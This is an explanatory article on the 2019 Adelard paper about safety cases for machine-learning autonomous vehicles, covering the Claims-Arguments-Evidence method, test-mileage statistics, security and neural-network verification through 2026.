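# "Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance": the 2019 Adelard paper on assuring machine learning and autonomy

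## Safety cases and the project behind the paper

*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* is an eight-page article about how engineers can justify trust in autonomous vehicles and other systems that depend on machine learning. Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf, Philippa Ryan Conmy and Gareth Fletcher of Adelard, a London safety consultancy, published it in September 2019 in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. They argue that neither compliance with standards nor test driving is enough on its own, and that developers should present an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that the system behaves as it must. Engineers already make such arguments, called safety cases, and Bloomfield and his colleagues propose adapting them to machine learning.

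### Compliance and argument

Assurance means giving justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety. Nobody can foresee every circumstance that a complex system will meet, or everything that could fail in it, so the computer scientist John Rushby wrote in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that the task is to find the most credible reasons for confidence that finite resources allow. In the oldest approach, engineers investigate accidents, work out which practices would have prevented them, and write those practices into codes that later builders must follow. This can work very well. Rushby cites British figures for steam boilers, whose explosions killed 636 people between 1866 and 1875 but 185 between 1886 and 1895, while the maximum pressures in factory boilers were rising steeply.

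Airliner software is still approved in much the same way. The current guidelines, DO-178C, contain 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a developer who meets them has complied. The guidelines do not explain why those objectives are enough when taken together, though Rushby supposes that the committee had reasons in mind. A developer may use a new method if they can show that it still meets the safety objectives, but this is hard to show without a written rationale for the standard methods to compare against. The safety record is nevertheless excellent. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, as distinct from faulty requirements. But that record comes from aircraft and methods that changed slowly, so it is weak evidence about anything very different.

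A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Bishop and Bloomfield (1998), in *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, define it in much the same way. Because the argument applies to a given environment, a case for a shuttle bus on a closed campus does not show that the same bus is safe in city traffic. Developers may use any evidence, including their compliance with standards, as long as they explain how it bears on the system's behaviour. Bloomfield and Bishop (2010), in *Safety and Assurance Cases*, sum up this attitude with the slogan "What has been achieved not how hard you have tried".

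The drawback of this freedom is that somebody must judge whether the argument is any good. Rushby points out that there is no generally agreed way to assess an argument that falls short of proof, and that people who build or review a case tend to notice evidence that confirms it.

An assurance case makes the same kind of argument as a safety case, but for any property, including security and reliability. The fuller project notes that followed the article, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), recommend a safety case where failure can lead directly to danger, and an assurance case for a component that affects safety only indirectly.

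### How Britain came to prefer safety cases

British regulators moved towards safety cases over several decades, often after a disaster. The nuclear industry began using them for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation in 1965 made them compulsory there. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Parliament based the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 on that advice. Offshore oil and gas still used an older system of work permits in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster recommended goal-based safety cases for that industry too. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, but the industry made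 other changes after Piper Alpha, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to safety cases.

Bloomfield and Bishop criticise prescriptive regulation because a company that has carried out every action on the regulator's list has done its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the list appears to be at fault. They also point out that prescriptions are based on past experience, so in an inventive industry they can be irrelevant or even dangerous, and over time they may keep companies from adopting better practice. This second weakness matters most for machine learning, which had little settled practice to prescribe.

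Early safety cases were prose documents, a format that worked poorly for computer-based systems. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that gave computers a larger role, including in the emergency shutdown system. Engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit the computers into it, so they required an explicit argument showing how the evidence met the safety goals. Practice was slow to change. In 1995 the researchers Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported that they still had to annotate and cross-reference every industrial safety case they studied before they could find the argument in it.

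### Claims, arguments and evidence

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is Adelard's method for making the argument in a safety case explicit. A claim is a statement about the system, or some part or activity connected with it, that a reviewer can judge true or false. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* gives "Unit testing is complete" as an example. Evidence is the factual material that ultimately supports a claim, such as design documents, test results, operating records or a formal proof. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It may be deterministic (a proof that a program meets its specification), probabilistic (a failure rate inferred from reliability tests) or qualitative (an appeal to the skills of the staff). A diagram of a case has the main claim at the top, layers of subclaims below, and evidence at the foot of each branch.

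The idea has roots in philosophy and law. In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin observed that anyone who moves from facts to a claim relies on some general principle that justifies the step, which he called a warrant. An argument in CAE serves as a warrant. The practice of drawing arguments as diagrams came from law, where the American jurist John Henry Wigmore had used it to chart the evidence in trials.

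Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance cases unfortunate. In ordinary logic, people who accept the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation between reasoning and subject matter because he was interested in fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby thinks engineers should keep it. Bloomfield and Bishop say that Adelard developed its approach somewhat independently of Toulmin, but they defend the spirit of his work. They argue that the assumptions behind a real safety judgement are often too rich for a logic diagram and belong in written narrative. Despite this disagreement, Bloomfield and Rushby worked together from 2020 on Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE.

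*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes the Goal Structuring Notation, an alternative to CAE developed at the University of York in the 1990s, as the notation that engineers use most. The two notations look much alike. According to Rushby, CAE puts more weight on justifying each step, whereas diagrams in the York notation often join a goal to its subgoals without stating a reason. CAE users can also leave out the reason, because Adelard's own guidance makes the argument box optional where the reasoning is obvious.

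### The five blocks, by example

In 2010 Bloomfield and Bishop complained that practitioners broke down their claims very informally and seldom made the reasoning explicit. To address this, Bloomfield and Netkachova studied real cases and derived five standard argument steps, the CAE blocks, which they presented in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (2014). The steps are concretion, decomposition, substitution, calculation or proof, and evidence incorporation. The blocks use a side claim to justify the step itself. A step is sound if the side claim and the subclaims together imply the claim above them.

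In an invented example of how the blocks fit together, the top claim is "the emergency brake is adequately safe". No test could confirm or refute that wording, so the first step is a concretion, which gives a claim a more precise meaning. The new claim might be that on a dry road, at up to 30 kilometres an hour, the vehicle stops within 12 metres of the point where an obstacle comes into view. The side claim is that stopping in this way is all that "adequately safe" requires of this brake. This is false if the vehicle will also drive in the rain, or if the brake sometimes engages for no reason and the car behind runs into it. An engineer who writes the side claim down has a good chance of noticing such gaps and adding the missing requirements.

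Next comes a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. Here the split is by component:

- The detector orders the brakes to act within half a second of the obstacle coming into view.
- From that order onwards, the brakes slow the vehicle by at least 6 metres per second every second.

The side claim is that these subclaims cover the whole stop, with no unaccounted-for delay between the order and the braking, and that the two limits together keep the vehicle within 12 metres. The part about distance needs a calculation block. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration, the stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*). At 30 kilometres an hour, or 8.3 metres per second, the vehicle travels about 4.2 metres before the brakes act and 5.8 metres afterwards, or 10 metres in all. The calculation needs its own side claim that the formula applies, which requires that the vehicle does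 not speed up during the delay and that the deceleration never drops below the stated figure.

Decomposition is easy to misuse. Rushby remarks that nobody can show an aircraft to be safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because the danger may lie in how the parts work together. Engineers can also decompose by operating mode, by environment or by phase of a system's life, and in each case they must ask whether the decomposition is complete. Rushby was surprised that Adelard's list of decompositions left out decomposition by hazard, which is one of the most common in practice. The side claim for that decomposition would be that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them in combination.

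The subclaim about the brakes concerns the vehicle customers will use, but the engineers have tested a prototype. A substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, in this case the prototype. Its side claim is that the two vehicles are alike in everything that affects braking, such as brakes, tyres and loaded weight. American regulators accept this kind of reasoning when a manufacturer shows that a new medical device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

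The branch ends with evidence incorporation, in which a result directly supports a claim. The result might be a report of 200 stops on a dry track, in which the prototype always slowed by at least 6.4 metres per second each second. The side claim is that the report is a fair record: the instruments were accurate, the testers left out no bad runs, and the runs covered the relevant speeds and loads. Even if the record is fair, 200 stops cannot prove that every future stop will be as good. One purpose of the blocks is to separate uncertain steps like this one from steps that follow strictly from their premises, so that reviewers know where judgement was used.

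The branch about the detector still needs evidence. If the detector is a machine-learning model, an engineer has no equally simple test to support that branch, and much of the 2019 article concerns what could be used instead. Unlike this small example, the authors' outline cases for autonomous vehicles often omit side claims. Bloomfield and colleagues explain in the 2020 notes that they did this for brevity, and that a real case would have to state and justify those claims.

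### Adelard and the TIGARS project

According to Bloomfield's 2019 talk *Security Informed Safety*, Adelard had worked on safety-critical computer systems since 1987, in industries including nuclear power, rail, defence and aviation. Bloomfield also held a post at City, University of London. The firm's interest in safety cases began with the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, in which Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and their colleague Froome took part. European and British nuclear research programmes later paid for much of the development. Adelard drafted the safety case requirements in the British defence standards. The 1997 version of one of these standards, Def Stan 00-55, was the first standard to explicitly require a safety case for software.

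A year later the firm published a full manual, the *ASCAD Manual*, which it now offers free to individuals. The manual covers new systems and existing ones that need a safety case retrospectively. Adelard also sells ASCE, a program for drawing and managing safety cases, so when its staff recommended CAE for machine learning in 2019, they had long experience with the method and a commercial interest in it.

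Some of the firm's earlier advice is hard to apply to machine learning and autonomy. Bishop and Bloomfield urged developers to plan the safety case along with the design, and cited the Darlington reactor protection system in Canada as a warning. Assessing its software took about 50 person-years, probably more than writing it, and delayed the start of the reactor. To limit such work and delays, they advised designers to keep designs simple, avoid novelty and make sure that evidence would be easy to obtain. A vehicle that navigates with a large neural network is complex and novel, and evidence of its safety is hard to obtain.

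The article came out of TIGARS (Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS), a project led by Adelard with City, University of London, Nagoya University, Kanagawa University and the Japanese company Witz as partners. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme, run jointly by the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation and the University of York, provided part of the funding. The partners wanted to find out where existing assurance methods fell short for the first generation of autonomous vehicles, try new kinds of analysis, and advise regulators and standards bodies.

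The project, Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS (TIGARS), began with a joint British and Japanese workshop and then examined an experimental vehicle, according to its University of York page. Bloomfield and colleagues published "Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance" while this work was under way and promised a more detailed public report. That report came out in February 2020 as two sets of notes, on subjects from formal verification and simulation to security and standards. They wrote the notes for an industry in which some companies understood machine learning but had never practised safety engineering, while others had long experience of safety engineering but little grasp of what autonomy would change.

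## The 2019 argument and its proposals for safety cases

Bloomfield and his colleagues gave separate arguments against relying only on standards and against relying only on test driving, and the two arguments have fared differently since 2019.

### Missing and unvalidated standards

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the field lacked validated standards, policies and guidance for such new technologies. The 2020 project notes give the details. The main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, dealt with malfunctions, but a neural network can misread a scene when nothing has broken. A newer document, ISO/PAS 21448, covered hazards of that kind, though Bloomfield and colleagues point out that it applied only up to level 2 automation, where a human driver still supervises. UL 4600, a standard written specifically for autonomous products, was a draft under ballot.

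Much of this has changed since 2019. The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600 in 2020. ISO published the full version of ISO 21448 in 2022 and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in 2024. The British Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act that same year, which requires ministers to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

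The claim that standards are missing is therefore out of date, though Adelard's *Autonomy*, an undated page on the firm's website, repeats the 2019 wording almost unchanged. The word "validated" is easier to defend, because validating a standard would mean showing that vehicles built to it are in fact safe, and the good record of airliner software took decades to accumulate.

Standards and safety cases are also less opposed than the 2019 article might suggest. UL 4600 relies on safety cases, and Bloomfield and colleagues observed in 2020 that most system-level standards and frameworks require a safety case or something like it.

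### How many miles a proof would take

The authors cite a statistical calculation to argue against relying on test driving, which they call "drive to safety". In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers.

Suppose that a vehicle has the same small probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If *F* equals the human rate, this chance shrinks as the miles add up. Once it has fallen to 5%, a perfect record gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the human one. For a confidence level *C*, the distance is

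*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *F*

The approximation works because *F* is very small. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. At 95% confidence the numerator is about 3.0, and the required distance is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components, which would still require 64 million miles.

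These figures assume that nobody dies during the trial. A single death raises the requirement at 95% confidence to about 435 million miles. It takes far longer to show that the vehicles are better than human drivers, or to measure their failure rate with any precision, as Kalra and Paddock found:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
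|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's larger estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism applies to vehicles much safer than human drivers, but not to the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock derived from the binomial distribution. For a vehicle with an 80% lower death rate, RAND's simpler formula for showing an improvement gives about 78 million miles, which cannot be right because even a vehicle with a perfect record would need 275 million.

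The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Developers keep changing their software, and each change makes the old miles weaker evidence about the present vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues add that security threats further weaken the mileage argument. They do not explain why, but an attacker chooses when to strike, so a long record without attacks is poor evidence of when one will first succeed. In the 2020 notes, Bloomfield and colleagues also make an ethical point, that developers should have reasonable assurance of safety before they expose the public to a trial.

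### The robotaxi record in 2026

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier, the total was just over 220 million (Waymo 2026). At that pace, the fleet would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in July.

This does not settle the question of deaths. Waymo counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together, so its headline figures do not show whether the miles meet the formula's requirement of being free of deaths. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would have had only about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a precise comparison. The national rate is also a poor basis for comparison because it includes motorcycles and rural roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

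The evidence about lesser crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

These are a company's figures about its own cars, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points the same way. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers first had to remove hundreds of redundant records from the companies' crash reports. Companies also report minor crashes more reliably than ordinary drivers do, which would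 tend to make the robotaxis look worse.

Even so, Waymo drove most of these miles after it had decided to carry passengers without a driver, so they could not have justified that decision. The company uses the crash figures as a check in hindsight. It decides whether a new software release is safe enough through an internal safety framework and a safety case.

A good record on one kind of road does not automatically transfer to another. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", but Waymo said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Bryan Reimer,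 a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

The argument against relying on mileage therefore still holds for deciding whether to release a system, and for new roads and new software. But for a service already running on familiar streets, mileage has become better evidence than the authors had reason to expect in 2019.

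### An outline case for a vehicle

As an alternative, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed drafting the safety case early and using it to find out what was missing. They wrote an outline in CAE for an experimental vehicle, beginning with claims about the vehicle in its social setting and working down to claims about parts such as the machine-learning model. The vehicle was a modified Yamaha golf cart, imagined as a taxi on private land. It combined off-the-shelf components, including image recognition and LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

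The authors worked through the outline top-down, asking which claims had to be true for the vehicle to deserve trust, and bottom-up, asking what the available tests, proofs and analyses could support. They recorded a research gap wherever these methods could not support a necessary claim. They also reviewed the literature, studied how their industrial partners developed the cart, and considered how people might use it over the next two years or so.

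In an invented example, a claim near the top might be that the cart will not hit pedestrians. Working down, the engineers find that the image recogniser must detect pedestrians in all the conditions the cart will meet. Working up, they find that their test results, which come from daytime photographs, support a much narrower claim. They can look for better evidence, keep the cart off the road at night, or add a second sensor so that less depends on the recogniser.

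The first of the 2020 notes contains a fuller version of the outline, organised around how much trust the system needs, whether it is trustworthy enough when it enters service, and whether it will remain so.

The top claim is that the system "meets key properties", which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge is vague. Engineers have to specify whether the system is a single vehicle or a whole transport service, and which properties matter. They suggest starting from published ethical principles, such as those of the European Union's expert group on AI, and turning them into properties of the system. The answers depend heavily on use, since a slow vehicle on a closed site needs different functions and performance from one that drives itself on a motorway. The notes also advise engineers to set requirements for the whole service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, before dividing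 them among the components.

For the second part, the outline divides the vehicle into components before it considers attributes such as timing and reliability. The order matters because safety is a property of the whole vehicle, whereas engineers can test the timing of a single camera. Each component needs claims that its requirements are right, that it meets them at deployment, and that it will continue to meet them. The case must then show that the components together produce the behaviour the vehicle needs. If the evidence for a machine-learning component is too weak, other layers of protection, such as a safety monitor, may reduce the need to trust it.

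The third part, on change, needs claims that agreed changes are adequate and are carried out, and that the organisation can detect when a change is necessary and hold people to account. For a sensor that uses machine learning, the changes may include new training data and new tools, and engineers may then have to validate the sensor again. The update system also needs protection, because an attacker could use it to reach the vehicle.

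Waymo's freeway troubles show why this part should have its own claims. The company had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May 2026, but according to Sataua, regulators said its cars continued to enter active construction zones. In the outline's terms, the claim that the agreed changes were adequate was false.

Bloomfield and colleagues call building a full case for an autonomous vehicle an open problem. Their project did not cover the supply chain or the much fuller justification that a real deployment would need, and they say the lowest-level claims in their outline need further research.

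### Requirements for a product that is still changing

The safety case had a gap near the top because a technology's eventual use was often undecided. Nobody can judge how much trust a technology needs, or what risks it brings, without knowing what people will use it for. But companies often develop autonomous vehicles in stages, building a platform to try out technologies, adding functions as these prove successful, and settling on a product later. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this cycle was typical of much of the industry and expected it to spread.

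The golf cart example shows that the same component can need very different levels of trust depending on where and how widely it is used. The cart's designers made it stop whenever the cruise control failed, which is reasonable on a quiet private site. Bloomfield and colleagues note that stopping in the middle of a road junction could be dangerous. If thousands of taxis shared the design, a single fault or attack might halt them together and cut off part of a city's transport.

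The authors therefore wanted developers to describe the eventual use early, including its scale, and to let the stricter requirements of that use shape the first trials. They considered a more agile alternative, in which engineers identify the requirements as they go, but this risks producing a design that does not scale or, in the extreme case, can never be deployed. However, a company that is still experimenting may not know what its product will be, and requirements written for an imagined city-wide fleet could burden a project that never leaves a campus. The authors do not explain how to balance these risks.

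### Security as part of safety

The same staged development also creates security problems, because companies tend to get the functions working first and plan to add protection later. Bloomfield and colleagues insist that a system is not safe if it is not secure. An attack can undermine a safety case in ways that ordinary faults do not. For example, one intruder may be able to disable two protective layers that may fail independently in normal use. An attacker could also tamper with the evidence, and defences weaken over time as attackers improve.

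To deal with this systematically, the authors turned to PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, published it in 2018. It covers an organisation's policy and culture, its development process, the upkeep of its defences, its response to incidents, the design of the product, and its contribution to the security of others. Adelard had developed the code, so the authors were recommending their own firm's work. Bloomfield and colleagues make five recommendations:

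1. Define the innovation cycle explicitly, and assess how feasible it is to add assurance and security to it and what effect this would have.
2. Consider the effect of security on safety at every stage. If the requirements are largely undefined at the start, assess whether the team can identify them along the way, and what that would mean for the architecture and the evidence.
3. Use PAS 11281 to identify the issues systematically, and map its clauses to a CAE assurance case.
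4. Consider adopting only part of the code, adapted to the project, to suit the innovation cycle.
5. Collect experience of writing safety cases that take account of security, and of bringing security into the safety analyses that the code requires.

When the team applied the code to the golf cart, they found that the cart's developers had addressed security only in a preliminary way. They expected industry generally to find the code challenging. The fourth recommendation allows for this difficulty but includes no rule for deciding which clauses can wait. Bloomfield and colleagues are more cautious about partial adoption in the 2020 notes, where they present it as something to consider when a project lacks the defined processes or information to apply the code in full.

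The notes also describe how the team examined the cart's design with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers use a list of guidewords to identify what could go wrong with each flow of data. For the flow from the camera, the guideword "no action" meant that no image arrived. A hardware fault or tampering with the lens could cause this, and either could make the cart stop unnecessarily. The team recommended automatic checks that the camera feed was live and the picture was good enough. They assumed a skilled and well-informed attacker, because anyone will be able to buy such a vehicle and practise on it.

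### Objections to the proposal

A safety case can show where evidence is missing but cannot supply it. RAND's arithmetic still applies to any road evidence used to support a claim about the rate of deaths. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing test driving with simulation, pilot studies and other methods, but warned that uncertainty would remain. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise call it an open question how to combine simulation with other evidence to give enough confidence. The outline lets a developer see a weak claim in time to restrict the vehicle's use or change its design. The article acknowledges the shortage of evidence and asks companies to share data on training, reliability and incidents in enough detail for independent research.

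Bloomfield and colleagues call flexibility the key advantage of their approach, but it could also let a company rely on weak evidence. A prescriptive standard at least sets a minimum, because a company cannot skip a test on the list. With a safety case, a company in a hurry could run an easy simulation and write a plausible paragraph arguing that the results apply to real roads. A skilled and independent reviewer might reject this, but the article gives no criteria for doing so. In 2020 Bloomfield and colleagues conceded that significant difficulties lay in reasoning and evidence rather than structure, and they proposed the stricter approach that became Assurance 2.0.

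It is also uncertain how much CAE itself helped find the gaps. The authors had reviewed the research literature and inspected the vehicle as well, and they did not compare their results with those of a team working without a safety case. They were unsure whether the existing CAE blocks would be enough for machine learning, and thought engineers might need new ones.

The article covers gaps in requirements, security and verification. It explicitly leaves out ethics, advanced safety analysis techniques, and the modelling of defence in depth and diversity (the use of dissimilar components that are less likely to fail together). The last omission is serious because the outlined argument depends on extra layers of protection wherever a machine-learning component cannot be trusted enough. Bloomfield and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether such protection was feasible for these systems.

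## What the authors found in verification and testing methods, 2019 to 2020

Bloomfield and his colleagues worked up from the bottom of their outline case, asking what they could establish with existing methods about a machine-learning component and the software around it. They looked at formal verification (mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification) and static analysis (examining program code for faults without running it). They also tested the golf cart in a laboratory and in a simulator.

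### Pointwise robustness

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that an image change too slight for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify the image. Many verification researchers then tried to prove pointwise robustness, which means that no such change could alter the network's answer for a given input. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every input *y* within a distance η of *x*.

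Take a classifier with two inputs, *a* and *b*, whose answer is the sign of 3*a* + 4*b* − 5. At the point (2, 1) the sum is 5, so the answer is positive. The answer changes at the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 5, and the straight-line distance from the point to that line is

|3 × 2 + 4 × 1 − 5| / √(3² + 4²) = 5 / 5 = 1

The classifier is therefore robust at (2, 1) for any η below 1. At η = 1 the neighbourhood includes the point (1.4, 0.2), where the sum is zero and the answer is no longer positive.

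The figure depends on how one measures distance. Researchers who work with images often limit the change to each pixel instead of using the straight-line distance. In the example, lowering both inputs by *d* lowers the sum by 7*d*, so the answer changes when *d* reaches 5/7, or about 0.71. Attackers can find such changes quickly with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error.

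A real network has a more complex boundary. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two cases, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Kuper, Katz and colleagues explain in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) that these cases make the search for a proof grow exponentially. The first method that Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed handled fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. A later one handled hundreds, but it relied on the assumption that only some neurons mattered for each input, which an attacker could exploit.

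### Why the authors gave it little weight

Beyond the problem of scale, Bloomfield and colleagues' main objection was that even a successful proof would show little about safety, because researchers had no principled way to choose η and used neighbourhoods that were arbitrary and conservative. A proof also covers only inputs close to one chosen input, and nobody can list all the images that a vehicle's camera will receive.

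Mathematical distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. The authors cite earlier work on image quality in which pictures equally far from an original looked drastically different from one another. For instance, slightly brightening a whole photograph can move it further from the original than blotting out a small, distant pedestrian.

Their last objection is that pointwise robustness protects against an attacker who must keep a change invisible, but the researchers they cite had found no compelling case in which an attacker needed to do so. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can cover the sign.

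The definition of robustness also has a weakness. It requires answers to agree but not to be correct, so a classifier that labels every image "car" counts as perfectly robust.

In the 2020 notes, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that they "fail to see the claim" about a vehicle's safety that pointwise robustness could support. That goes a little too far, because a proof of pointwise robustness could support the narrow claim that camera noise up to a measured level does not change the answers on a set of test images. If a component has only a few inputs, engineers may also be able to cover their whole range with neighbourhoods, so that no future input falls outside them. The objection is sound for a camera, which can produce far too many images to cover.

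### Reluplex and the missing specification

Some verification tools could already check more useful properties. Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented one in *Reluplex* (2017) and tested it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on horizontal manoeuvres to avoid collisions. The prototype used neural networks in place of the large lookup table in an existing version.

To use such a tool, an engineer writes down a property, such as the invented example that the network never advises a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away and receding. The tool turns the network into linear equations and ReLU conditions, adds the opposite of the property, and searches for an input that satisfies them all, which would be a counterexample. If the tool proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range, including untested ones. Reluplex limits the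 number of cases by splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, which let it handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

This worked because engineers had already specified how the system should behave, which they could do because its inputs were a few quantities with a physical meaning. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, and nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a pedestrian is present, whatever the clothing, posture or light. Engineers use machine learning for this task because they cannot write such a formula, which would itself be a pedestrian detector.

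Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that Reluplex and similar techniques suit systems that engineers could also have programmed conventionally. They thought vision systems might be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for vehicle safety, although a safety monitor might reduce how much engineers need to prove about them. They were more hopeful about planning components, and recommended developing new safety specifications and designing networks that are easier to verify.

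### Network verification by 2026

Verification tools have since improved a great deal, and researchers have compared them in an international competition held every year from 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes test problems that include the ACAS Xu network, with 13,000 parameters, and an image classifier with 138 million. The organisers ranked 7 tools in 2025 and 13 in 2026.

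These sizes can give too favourable an impression, because a tool has limited time for each problem and may fail to reach an answer. Most of the image problems still concern pointwise robustness. In one set, the task is to prove that an answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The networks in this set are vision transformers that the designers had to shrink to two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Proving that such a network is robust on one image is a technical achievement, but it provides very weak evidence about a vehicle.

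Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). One difficulty is that many tools analyse networks as if their arithmetic were exact, while computers round numbers. In earlier competitions the organisers allowed counterexamples to break the specification slightly, so they could in principle have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another's counterexample to it. They tightened the rules in 2026, but the result in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network. In a safety case, a proof about a mathematical model supports a claim about the vehicle only if the two match. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists this match among the main tests of verification evidence.

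Researchers have found more properties worth proving. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate an aircraft component's remaining working life. The properties to check include monotonicity, meaning that the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs change. One of the competing tools can also check a network that controls a moving system, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. Both examples support the authors' view that specifications are possible for some machine-learning components.

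Putting an image generator in front of the network is the most direct answer to their objection about perception. In one competition problem, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. This makes the specification easy to write, because it requires the estimate to be close to the distance given to the generator. Another problem takes a similar approach to a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft, using the aircraft's position and heading.

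But a proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce, so if the generator never produces a vehicle with its lights off in fog, the proof does not cover that case. In CAE terms this is a substitution, and its side claim is that the generated images represent everything the real camera will see. That claim is about as hard to justify as the original claim about perception. The specification objection therefore still holds for a general task such as detecting every pedestrian, but it is weaker for narrow tasks in which a few numbers describe the scene.

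### Faults in the YOLO code

A vehicle also depends on ordinary software that loads the network, prepares its images and does its calculations. Bloomfield and colleagues examined the code of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an open-source image-recognition program that their partners had used in an early version of the golf cart's speed control. They used Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial static analysis tool, to look for bugs and check the code against the MISRA guidelines for safety-critical C code.

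The analysis covered the main classification program and the YOLO libraries, including the code for training, image handling and matrix calculations. It also covered outside code for graphics processors and webcams, where several operations may run at once and interfere with each other. The tool flagged these kinds of fault:

| Fault | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Insecure handling of files and memory | An attacker could hijack files or overwrite memory |
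| Files left open and memory never released | Unpredictable behaviour, crashes or corrupted data |
| Many unchecked calls to the function that releases memory | The network could load wrong but plausible weights |
| Possible divisions by zero in the training code | Crashes if the system trains while in use |
| Violations of two mandatory MISRA rules | Undefined behaviour after reading a corrupted configuration file, or memory leaks |
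| Conflicting access to a stored webcam image | A corrupted display, or missed, misclassified or imaginary objects |

Wrong but plausible weights are especially worrying because the program would keep running and the error might go unnoticed. The effects of such faults are also harder to trace in machine learning than in conventional software. A programmer can usually see what an ordinary array of data is for, but a wrong value inside a network may change its answer or make no difference.

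The authors did not show that any of these faults affected the cart's driving, or even changed a classification. They listed possible effects but left tracing which functions the faults would reach for later work. Some of the code was unlikely to run in a vehicle. The webcam fault was in a demonstration program, and the authors had to imagine a car that used it to show the driver what the classifier saw. Their best evidence of real danger comes from other researchers, who found a robot in which an invalid number could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

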